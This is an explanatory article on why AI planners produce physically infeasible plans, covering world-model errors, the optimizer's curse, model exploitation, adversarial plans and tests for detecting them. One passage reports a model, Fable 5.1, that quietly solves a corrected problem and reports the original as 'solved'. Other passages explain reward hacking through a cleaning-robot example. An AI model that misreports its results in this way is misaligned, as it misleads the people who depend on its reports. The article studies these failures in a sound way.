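# Physically impossible plans: how AI agents come to make them, and how to detect and reject them

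## What makes a plan physically impossible, and where the mistake enters

A plan is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out, given the materials, objects and conditions it names. AI agents sometimes produce such plans because they choose actions by predicting the results, and the predictions can be wrong.

An *agent* is any system that takes in observations and acts toward a goal, whether it steers a robot arm or designs a bridge for people to build. Its *world model* is whatever it uses to predict the effects of its actions. In *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The *planner* is the part of the agent that searches for actions, or for a design, that the world model predicts will reach the goal. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, while a *design* specifies the parts, shape and materials of a thing to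 be built. Some tasks require both. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed small robots to cross obstacle courses, and each entry consisted of a list of connected parts and a timed program for the motors.

Suppose a wheeled robot stands four metres from its charger, with a wall in between and a door off to one side. The planner compares three plans: drive straight ahead, go through the door, or stay put. The world model predicts that these will leave the robot 0.1, 0.3 and 4 metres from the charger. The planner picks the first because its predicted distance is the smallest, but the wall stops the robot two metres from the charger. The 0.1 metres is the plan's *predicted cost*, and the two metres is its *true cost*. The route through the door, which the planner had also considered, would have worked.

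*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this kind of planning as choosing the sequence of H actions that minimises the distance between the predicted end state and the goal. H is the *horizon*, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The formula does not include the true end state, so a planner can choose a plan that the world model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when executed. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) calls such a plan an *adversarial plan*.

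### Four ways a plan can be infeasible

*Infeasible* is broader than *impossible* and means that a plan cannot succeed as specified. Separating the causes is useful because each one takes different evidence to detect.

Some plans break a law of nature. No heat engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, where T_hot is the temperature of its heat source and T_cold is the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvin. With a source at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 50%. A design that requires 60% can't work with any materials or budget, and a checker needs only the two temperatures to reject it.

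Other plans exceed a limit that follows from a physical law and the stated materials together. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, used a steel beam on three supports that collapses when the load reaches 1.701 times a reference value. One of their problems loads it to 2.211 times that value, about 30% above the collapse load. No state of the beam satisfies the stated mechanics at that load, so a question about the bending left in it afterwards has no answer. Whether such a plan is impossible depends on the specification. Two beam sections of different strength meet at the middle support, and standard theory uses the weaker one there. If the stronger one were used instead, 14 of the 20 overloaded beams in the main test set could carry their loads.

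A plan can also contradict the geometry or the state of the scene. In one test by Tian and colleagues, a simulated agent had to pass through a door into the next room. The world model predicted that the final plan would get it there, but in execution the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. The state of a scene changes as a plan proceeds, so whether a step is possible can depend on when it happens. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (2026) reports that the language model Gemma-3-27B-IT produced a plan that poured into an upside-down bowl. Two stronger models included a step to turn the bowl over first.

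The hardest failures to foresee come from effects that the world model omits. Nehme and colleagues built 15 robots that had passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts. None crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart, gears came out of mesh and loads shifted. Only building the robots revealed that they were infeasible, because nothing in the written specifications ruled them out. A checker with only those documents could not have justified calling them impossible.

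A task that an agent cannot do only because it lacks a tool or a permission is not physically impossible. A robot without a screwdriver cannot remove a screw, and a robot barred from a laboratory cannot fetch a sample from it, but the same plan works once the robot has the screwdriver or permission to enter. Confusing the two kinds of failure makes test results misleading. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and an impossible one. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 10 of the impossible versions and 14 of the valid ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. A score that counted refusals would credit the model with ten detections, although it had not identified any of the problems as impossible.

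### Four kinds of world model, and how each goes wrong

Zhu uses "world model" only for models that a machine has learned. A wider sense that includes simulators and lists of hand-written rules is more useful for checking plans, because planners use these in the same way and errors in them do the same damage.

A *trained network* learns to predict from recorded examples. It reproduces the errors in those recordings and has little basis for predicting situations they don't cover. Tian and colleagues traced the plans that ended behind the wall to faulty records. In the training images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions moved only one. The network learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The network's error on held-out data, the usual measure of its quality,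 looked normal, which makes this kind of fault easy to miss.

A *physics simulator* computes motion from equations that people wrote. According to *Physical AI* (2026), its predictions can be wrong because its parameters are inaccurate or because it leaves out a mechanism. The first RoboBuilder simulator had both problems. It modelled a friction pin as holding 24.5 newton-millimetres, but a bench test measured 4.5. It also didn't model joints peeling apart under overload or bevel gears slipping.

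Contact between solid bodies is particularly hard to simulate. Exact contact forces take a lot of computation, so many engines soften the contact, which lets objects sink into each other (*CLASH*, 2026). Engines that treat contact as hard can also go wrong. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which a robot set a can down inside a basket. The engine, PhysX, detected a nonexistent overlap between the can and the basket wall and corrected it within one four-millisecond step. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, the can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. A faulty simulator can therefore cause *false rejection*, the refusal of a feasible plan, as well as *false acceptance*, the passing of an infeasible one.

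*Written action rules* state each action's *preconditions* (what must be true before the agent can take it) and *effects* (what it changes). Researchers mostly write them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In the kitchen world of *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the preconditions for grabbing an object are that the agent's hands are empty and the object can be grabbed, and the effect is that the agent holds it. A planner applies such a rule by checking the preconditions against the current list of facts, deleting the facts that the action makes false, and adding the ones it makes true (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026, *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*).

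The typical error is a wrong or missing line in the rules. If the rule for picking things up omits the empty-hands condition, a plan can put ten objects in one hand and still count as valid. If the rule for moving a cup doesn't delete its old position, the cup ends up recorded in two places at once. An unnecessary precondition rules out plans that would work. Rules that a machine learns from examples have the same defects. *UniDomain* (2025) learns rules from robot demonstrations. Among the rule sets that failed, 39% lacked a critical action, and 35% of failures involved contradictory preconditions and effects within one action. Repeated testing and correction removed all of these faults.

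The last kind of world model is a *language model's own knowledge*, learned mostly from text. Zhu cautions that training a model to continue text does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues asked six language models to plan 100 cooking tasks and checked the plans against their kitchen rules. The most common errors that blocked a step were violations of the body's limits, such as reaching for an egg while already holding a bowl. Other errors involved the state of the scene, such as opening a refrigerator that was already open or pouring from an empty container. The best of the six models produced 17 faultless plans. Developers have since released stronger models, so the kinds of error are a better guide to current models than the error rate.

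An agent can give a bad answer even when its world model is right. One problem in the earlier of Yang and Wang's two studies concerns a beam lying on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. The loads imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 millimetres, and in the valid version a gauge reading matches this. The impossible version changes the reading to 2.84 millimetres *down*. Two Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, got the physics wrong. Sonnet took the reading as proof that the end had stayed in contact, and Haiku based its whole answer on the reading. A third, Fable 5.1, wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the bed, set it aside, solved the corrected problem, and reported the original as "solved". OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra found the same contradiction and answered "cannot solve". A better grasp of mechanics would have helped Sonnet and Haiku but not Fable, which had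 the mechanics right and misreported the result. A program that reads only the status line would see "solved" from all three.

### An early case: the game without fireballs

The best-known early example is from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which tested whether an agent could learn a task entirely inside a learned copy of its environment. In the task, taken from the video game Doom, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

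From recordings of 10,000 games played at random, one network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. Together they formed a world model, a playable imitation of the game. An evolutionary search then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable values, inside this imitation by keeping the settings that kept the agent alive longest. The search ran over controllers instead of sequences of actions, but like any planner, it judged its candidates only by the world model's predictions.

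In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. They worked in the imitation because it was only approximate, and the search had found places where it was wrong. Researchers now call a search's preference for such errors *model exploitation*.

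Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the imitation less predictable. Their second network gave probabilities for what would come next, and a setting called temperature controlled how random each draw from those probabilities was. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 runs.

| Temperature | Average survival in the learned game | Average survival in the real game |
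|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent acting at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did no better than chance in the real one. Anyone choosing by the learned score would have picked the worst of the five. Added randomness helped up to a point, but at 1.30 the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less from it and scored only just above the threshold in the real game.

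In the top row, at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller didn't have to discover a trick, because its world had no fireballs, just as the first RoboBuilder simulator left out gear slippage. The scores look the same whether the model omits an effect or the agent exploits one, so telling the two apart requires looking at the agent's behaviour.

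### The order of the checks

The planner should be tested before anyone relies on its plans. No check on individual plans is perfect, so the more bad plans the planner produces, the more will get through. Suppose a checker wrongly passes one infeasible plan in ten. Out of every 200 plans, it will let through one bad plan if 5% are infeasible, and twelve if 60% are. Estimating how often the planner's plans are infeasible takes little work, since the test that Tian and colleagues propose can start with about 50 problems.

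After that, each plan should go through the checks that take little work before those that take more. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* that, given written rules, a computer can verify a sequence of actions in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Finding a valid sequence is in general PSPACE-hard, and no known method for that class of problems stays manageable as they grow. Verification can still give the wrong answer if the rules are wrong or incomplete.

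In RoboBuilder, a validator first checked each robot design against the building rules, a simulator then ran it, and people built only designs that had passed. Assembling, repairing and testing the 135 robots they built took an estimated 240 hours, a little under two hours each. The agents had simulated 12,774 different robots, which would have taken about 23,000 hours to build, repair and test at the same rate.

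Quick checks can also show that a plan is impossible, but not that it is possible. For example, a load above a beam's collapse limit makes the verdict "impossible" without a simulation. The verdict stays "unknown" if the load is below the limit, because a beam that is strong enough may still rest on a joint that pulls apart.

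## Why a planner finds the errors in its model

A plan's predicted cost is its true cost plus the world model's error about that plan. In the example of the robot and its charger, driving at the wall ranked first because the model's error for that plan was −1.9 metres. The planner compares only predicted costs, so it cannot distinguish a good plan from one whose cost the model underestimates.

### The optimizer's curse

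The problem arises even if the model's errors average zero for every plan. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes three options whose true values are all zero, with independent estimates that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get zero. Likewise, when a planner minimises cost under the same assumptions, the lowest of three predicted costs is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true cost.

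The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007), it averages 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart. The chance of picking the best of the three options is 33% when their true values are equal, 73% when they lie one standard deviation apart, and 98% when they lie three apart. A planner is therefore fairly safe when it compares one good plan with two terrible ones, but when it compares hundreds of similar plans, errors in its model largely determine which one it picks.

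So a winning plan's predicted cost is poor evidence that the plan is good. Trusting such predictions is a common mistake outside AI too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefit of a decision rule from a fitted model, a method that overstates the benefit because of the winner's curse.

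### How the effect grows with the search

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the expected harm from these errors. Suppose the planner chooses among N candidates fixed in advance, and the errors in their estimated costs average zero, are independent of the true costs, and have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then the expected true cost of the chosen plan is at most 2σ√(2 ln N) above that of the best candidate.

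The bound holds because the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so the chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's. Writing each predicted cost as true cost plus error and rearranging shows that the chosen plan's extra true cost is at most the best plan's error minus the chosen plan's error. That difference cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the N candidates. On average, the largest error is at most σ√(2 ln N) and the smallest is at least −σ√(2 ln N), so the average gap is at most 2σ√(2 ln N). The errors need not be independent. An error that all candidates share cancels out, so σ measures only the part that varies between plans.

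| Candidates, N | Average underestimate of the winner, if all plans are equally good and errors are independent and normal | √(2 ln N) | Ceiling on the extra true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.5 | 3.0σ |
| 30 | 2.0σ | 2.6 | 5.2σ |
| 300 | 2.9σ | 3.4 | 6.8σ |
| 9,000 | 3.8σ | 4.3 | 8.5σ |

The ceiling rises slowly with the number of candidates, by about a quarter when going from 300 to 9,000. A higher ceiling doesn't necessarily mean a worse plan. If all the candidates are equally good, a larger search lowers the chosen plan's predicted cost without changing its true cost.

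A larger search does harm when the model is much less reliable about some plans than about others. Suppose a robot arm has to set a block down within 3 centimetres of a mark. The model correctly predicts that one familiar plan will miss by 2 centimetres. The other candidates are unfamiliar and would all miss by 5 centimetres, and the model's errors about them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The planner will pick a bad plan if the model underestimates at least one of these misses by more than 3 centimetres, and it does so for about one unfamiliar plan in 740. The chance of a bad choice is 0.4% with three unfamiliar candidates, 4% with 30, 33% with 300, and almost 100% with 9,000.

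Most planners also don't work from a fixed list. The planner Jia and colleagues studied uses the *cross-entropy method*, which draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 10 with the lowest predicted cost, draws the next 300 around those, and repeats for 30 rounds. If a sequence does well in the first round because of an error, later rounds sample more heavily near it, where the model probably makes similar errors. The candidates then depend on the errors, which breaks an assumption of the proof. Jia and colleagues add that real errors depend on the action, grow with distance from the training data, and do not average zero. They therefore treat the formula as a prediction to test. In one set of simulated tasks, a search four times larger nearly always lowered the predicted cost but lowered the true cost less than half the time.

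Other planners use the slope of the predicted cost to adjust every action at once in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) compares this to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input until a network gives the output they want. Here the agent is in effect attacking its own model, and a more efficient optimizer is more likely to find actions whose cost the model wrongly predicts to be low.

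They demonstrated this on a benchmark chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a network on records of a conventional controller running the reactor, then used a slope-following planner to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The plan switched the valves abruptly. Its outcome was far from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded the 300-kilopascal limit. They found no such exploitation when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, which has little to control and which the model soon predicted accurately. On a simulated running robot with more joints to control, the slope-following planner exploited the model badly, and the cross-entropy method exploited it less.

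### Why errors grow away from the training data

World models are usually trained by minimising the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states, as *SkyJEPA* (2026) sets out for a drone. The average includes only recorded state-action pairs, so it doesn't penalise wrong predictions for other pairs, where the network's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

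*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reviews the same problem in agents that learn from a fixed set of records. Uncertainty should be much larger for actions outside the data, and the estimated value of those actions can be too high. An agent that learns by trial and error eventually tries an overrated action, fails, and adds the failure to its data, but an agent that plans with a fixed model doesn't correct its estimates this way.

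Pessimistic errors do less visible harm. If the model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar plan will fail, the planner passes over it and at worst misses an opportunity. Only optimistic errors make the planner more likely to choose a plan. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even if the grasp missed it. Better search cannot fix this, because the error is in the prediction, and a stronger planner will find these false grasps more reliably.

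### Why errors grow with each step

To look several steps ahead, a world model usually predicts one step, takes the prediction as its new starting point, and predicts the next. After the first step it is therefore working from a state that is slightly wrong, and each further prediction adds an error of its own. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, give a bound on the total. Suppose each single-step prediction is off by at most e, and one step of the model stretches the difference between two states by at most a factor L. Then the error after k steps is at most

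e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With a single-step error of 1 millimetre, the bound comes to:

| L | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| 1.5 | 113 mm | 6.6 m |

A ball settling in a bowl has an L below one, because different starting points lead to the same resting place. A gripper closing near the edge of a cup has an L above one, because a shift of a millimetre can determine whether it catches the rim or slides past. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that values above one are normal in tasks with a lot of contact. It also proposes predicting the end state in a single step, which avoids magnifying errors step after step, but that prediction becomes harder to learn as the horizon grows.

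The formula gives a worst case, and actual models vary. *SmallWorlds* (2025) measured the errors of four world models over increasing horizons. One, MoSim, was fairly accurate over short horizons, but its errors then grew exponentially. The total error of the other three changed much less. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest. A model's accuracy over one step therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy over fifty. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies, including shorter horizons and models that estimate their own uncertainty, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

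A longer horizon also increases the number of possible plans. With four possible actions at each step, there are 256 plans of four steps and about a million of ten. The planner then chooses among more candidates, with larger errors in them.

### When the model and reality rank policies in opposite orders

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that for large sets of policies, a planner can exploit even a good model unless the model ranks every policy correctly by value. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* is the total reward it earns on average, so here higher is better.

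Write J(π) for the value of a policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) for its value according to the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In other words, the policy with the higher value in the model has the lower value in reality. The robot's choice between the door and the wall is an example. The definition concerns only the order of the policies, so a model that underestimates every value by half is harmless, but tiny errors may still reverse the order of two policies.

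The theorem excludes *trivial* models, which give all policies the same value, and *equivalent* models, which rank them all in the same order as in reality. Any other model is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning a policy and every policy that differs from it by a sufficiently small change in action probabilities. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state meets this condition.

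The proof uses the gradients of J and Ĵ. At any policy, the gradient of J is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the true value fastest, and the gradient of Ĵ is the corresponding direction for the model's value. If the two gradients point in different directions, some change raises one value and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that J and Ĵ rank in opposite orders. The only way to avoid such a pair is for the gradients to point the same way throughout the open set. But with finitely many states and actions, value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to all policies. The model would then be equivalent to reality, which the theorem has already excluded.

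The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It establishes that an inverted pair exists, but not that such pairs are common, that the differences are large, or that a planner would ever choose the worse policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that inversions also occur among policies within any given margin of the best. But if that margin is 0.1 in true value, choosing the worse policy of the pair loses at most 0.1. The theorem does not apply to a planner that compares 300 fixed action sequences, because a finite list contains no open set. An imperfect model may rank all 300 correctly. The proofs cover only finite numbers of states and actions, while the positions and speeds of a real robot vary continuously.

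### The comparison with reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on a flawed statement of the goal but badly on what its designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards it only for the attic. The robot then gets more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. The robot may predict the result of every action perfectly, because the error is in the reward. Model exploitation comes from errors in prediction instead, and can happen even when the reward is right.

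A feasibility check can catch a plan that exploits an error in the model, because that plan would fail when executed, but it won't reject the plan to clean only the attic, which works exactly as specified.

Model exploitation and reward hacking are mathematically similar. The gradient proof covers both, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues show how to turn any case of model exploitation into one of reward hacking, though the reverse is not always possible. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and each policy always presses one particular button, no mistake about the rest of the world can change the ranking of the policies.

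Rewards and models also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists in this case, under conditions that Bhamidipaty and colleagues have since tightened slightly. No such guarantee holds for models, but in the counterexample every possible model ranks the task's three policies in the same order, so there is nothing to exploit.

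*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a more lenient definition of reward hacking, proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts only cases where optimising the flawed reward does worse than some reference policy. If we apply this definition to planning, whether a plan counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. Driving at the wall leaves the robot closer to its charger than staying put would, but not as close as using the door, so it counts only if the reference policy uses the door.

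### How far ahead a model is safe to use

Small inversions may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also introduce a tolerance, ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies such that the first is better by more than ε in reality, but the second is better by more than ε in the model. They then calculate the longest horizon at which no such pair can exist.

The horizon in this calculation is not a hard cut-off. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is less than one, and the *effective horizon* is the sum of these weights, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps. The model's error, δ, is the *total variation distance*: the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states, measured at the state and action where the difference is greatest. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the *safe horizon*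 is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101.

The formula rests on a result in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) about how errors in probability accumulate. After one step, the model's distribution over states overlaps the true one by at least 1 − δ, and after t steps by at least (1 − δ)^t. With δ = 0.01, the overlap is at least 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. Older proofs add another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. With the overlap bound, the error in any policy's value is at most h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ) for an effective horizon h. An inversion larger than ε on both sides requires a value error above ε for at least one of the two policies, and H is the horizon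 at which the limit reaches ε. Lobel and Parr also show that the policy a model rates best falls short of the best one by at most twice this limit.

A simple case reaches the limit exactly. A robot earns one point for each step it stays on a platform. It can move in a safe way or in a risky way that has a 1% chance of making it fall off at each step, but its model has the two the wrong way round. At an effective horizon of 11, always moving the safe way is worth 11 points and always moving the risky way is worth 10. The model swaps these values, so it rates the risky way exactly one point above the safe way, when it is really one point below.

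A model that is a hundred times better therefore has a horizon only about nine times as long, partly because the tolerance stays at one point while the maximum total grows. One point is 9% of the maximum at 11 steps and 1% at 101. If the tolerance is instead a constant one-eleventh of the maximum, the same limit gives a horizon of 1 + 0.1/δ, which is 1,001 steps for the better model, about 91 times as long as for the original.

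The formula is hard to apply to a real planner because δ is the error at the worst state and action. If a model is certain that a robot will pass through a wall, δ is 1, and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. A low average error on held-out data does not rule this out. In continuous space, a model that is certain a block will be one millimetre from its true position also has a δ of 1, because it gives the true position no probability. The formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off between accuracy and horizon than for certifying a particular robot.

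### What replanning can correct

Many agents carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result, and plan again. Each new plan starts from an observed state instead of a predicted one, which keeps prediction errors from building up over the whole task. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns for such an agent in Acrobot Swingup, where it swings a two-part pendulum upright. The paper tentatively attributes this to the short planning horizon and to replanning after each step. The comparison covers only this task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run.

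Replanning does not correct the model's errors. A robot stopped by a wall missing from its model will plan again with the same model and may drive into the wall again. Boney and colleagues found that replanning made exploitation worse in their running robot, because each search continued from the previous solution and the planner therefore spent more total effort on every action. Replanning also needs an observation after each step, and an agent that designs a bridge gets none until someone has built it.

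## Testing a planner for this failure, and repairing it

Measuring how often a planner exploits its model requires executing its plans and comparing the results with the model's predictions. Most planners tested this way use the cross-entropy method, which draws each new set of candidate sequences around the best of the previous set. The plan is the average of the best sequences from the last iteration.

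### Executing the plan after every iteration

This search has a complete plan after every iteration, and Tian and colleagues built their test on that fact. It has four steps:

1. Choose about 50 problems, each with a start and a goal, that nobody used to tune the planner.
2. Run the planner once on each problem with its usual settings, and save its current plan after every iteration.
3. Execute every saved plan from the same start and record whether it reaches the goal.
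4. Count the problems that at least one saved plan solves, then count how many of those the final plan fails.

The planner's *adversarial rate* is the second count divided by the first. In each problem in the second count, the search had a working plan and replaced it with one that fails.

The test gave one of its worst results on Wall, a task that requires passing through a door into the next room. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features that an image-recognition network extracts from a scene, and the planner measures cost as the distance between the predicted features and those of a goal image. The planner drew 300 sequences of 25 actions in each of 30 iterations. Its current plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 iterations, the highest share in the search, and 39% after 30. In a search of 60 iterations, the share fell to 28%. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the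 true cost rose after iteration 11. In the run that ended on the wrong side of the wall, the plan after 10 iterations had reached the goal.

The planner found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those, an adversarial rate of 52%. Tian and colleagues could compare the predicted costs of the working and failing plans on 61 problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time.

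The study covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost between 0% and 8%. The seven included all three world models and both planners. The second planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with better predicted outcomes.

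Newly solved problems offset some of the losses. On Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the planner solved 152 of 200 problems at one iteration or another, but only about 136 at its best single iteration and 127 at the end. Its final plans failed 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but the net loss since the best iteration was only about nine because the planner had also solved others. On Wall, the net loss was about 25 problems. Plotting success after each iteration, as well as calculating the rate, is therefore useful because it shows the net loss.

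Fifty problems are enough to identify a planner like the one on Wall, but not to classify a borderline case. Suppose a planner solves 40 of the problems at some iteration, but its final plans fail on three of those 40. The rate is then 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20%, which includes planners from both groups above.

The usual way of scoring planners can hide this failure. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans get worse, and then lets the agent plan again. The agent solved 88% of the problems this way by its second plan.

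Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the amount of search at a single decision in PushT, a task in which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a given position. Chen tested eight scenes with two world models each, for 16 cases. In each case, Chen replayed the same first ten commands, then gave the next plan 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement and every later plan 8. The agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 cases respectively, and the extra rounds never turned a failure into a success. In one case, going from 4 to 8 rounds lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but made the agent fail where it had succeeded. All the changes in outcome occurred in one scene, and Chen did not identify the cause. The experiment shows that extra search can make a plan fail, but it is too small to estimate how often.

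### Why the predictions do not give bad plans away

Recognising a bad plan from the model's own predictions would be much easier than executing it to see whether it fails. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this, measuring each by its AUROC, the chance that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

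| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Novelty scores work poorly here because they are meant to flag predictions unlike the training data, and these predictions look ordinary. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result resembles the goal, which is a normal scene. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Scores based on the size of the planned actions did little better, reaching 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

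### Whether the search or the model is at fault

The adversarial rate leaves out problems that the planner never solved at any iteration. Wall had 26 of these. A planner can fail such a problem because it never tried a good plan, or because it tried one but the model scored a bad plan higher. Jia and colleagues call the first a *search failure* and the second a *scoring failure*, and distinguish them using problems with known solutions.

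Jia and colleagues replayed the actions from a 30-step stretch of a recorded demonstration in the simulator and made the final scene the goal, so the recorded actions were a known solution. When the planner failed such a problem, they compared the known solution's predicted cost with the lowest predicted cost among the candidates the planner had tried. If the known solution's cost was lower, the planner would have chosen it had the search found it, so the search was at fault. Otherwise, the model had given some other candidate a predicted cost at least as low as that of a plan that works, and they counted a scoring failure.

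On PushT, the planner with DINO-WM solved 62 of 96 problems, and 29 of its 34 failures were search failures. In an earlier set of 64 problems, 900 of the candidates from each search were also executed. In 17 of 20 failures, none of those candidates succeeded, so perfect choice among them would have solved only the other three.

Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and turning taps, gave the opposite result. The planner solved 45 of 112 problems, and none of its 67 failures was a search failure. The model assigned the known solutions a typical cost of 0.58, although their true cost was zero, and assigned the planner's choices a lower cost of 0.32. The cost measure itself was sound, since it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the scenes the simulator actually reached. When applied to the model's predictions of those scenes, its AUROC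 was only 0.54.

Search failures call for more or better candidates. On PushT, a search four times larger raised the number of solved problems from 62 to 70. Adding 100 similar recorded motions to the final candidates raised the number to 78, including all of the original 62, and starting the search from such motions raised it to 80. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered predicted costs, but the number of solved problems fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, the number rose from 27 to 34, though that difference could be chance.

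Scoring failures require a better model or less reliance on the current one. Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 most similar recorded motions and executed the average without using the model. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld problems, whereas using the model to choose among the same 30 motions solved 84 or 87, depending on the model. The method has narrow uses, though. It needs many recordings of similar tasks and the hand's target position, and without that position it solved only 13 problems. On Wall it solved 3 of 64 problems, because the recorded paths go through the door at different times and their average misses it.

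The diagnosis applies only to a particular model and distance to the goal. When Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's prediction network at a lower numerical precision, the share of PushT failures caused by scoring rose from 22% to 80%. When they placed the goals twice as far away, scoring caused half the failures. Anyone who compresses a model to fit on a robot should therefore repeat the test afterwards.

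The two studies' explanations for failures on Wall can both be right. Tian and colleagues blame the model, while Jia and colleagues labelled 19 of 25 failures as search failures. The model may rate a bad plan above a working one that the search found earlier, while rating a third plan, which the search never found, above both. Jia and colleagues used a scripted path through the door as their known solution, and in those 19 cases it had a lower predicted cost than any candidate in the final iteration. Both groups' remedies also helped in their own tests. Jia and colleagues raised the number solved from 39 to 59 of 64 by starting from recorded motions, and Tian and colleagues nearly doubled the success rate with the round-trip check described below.

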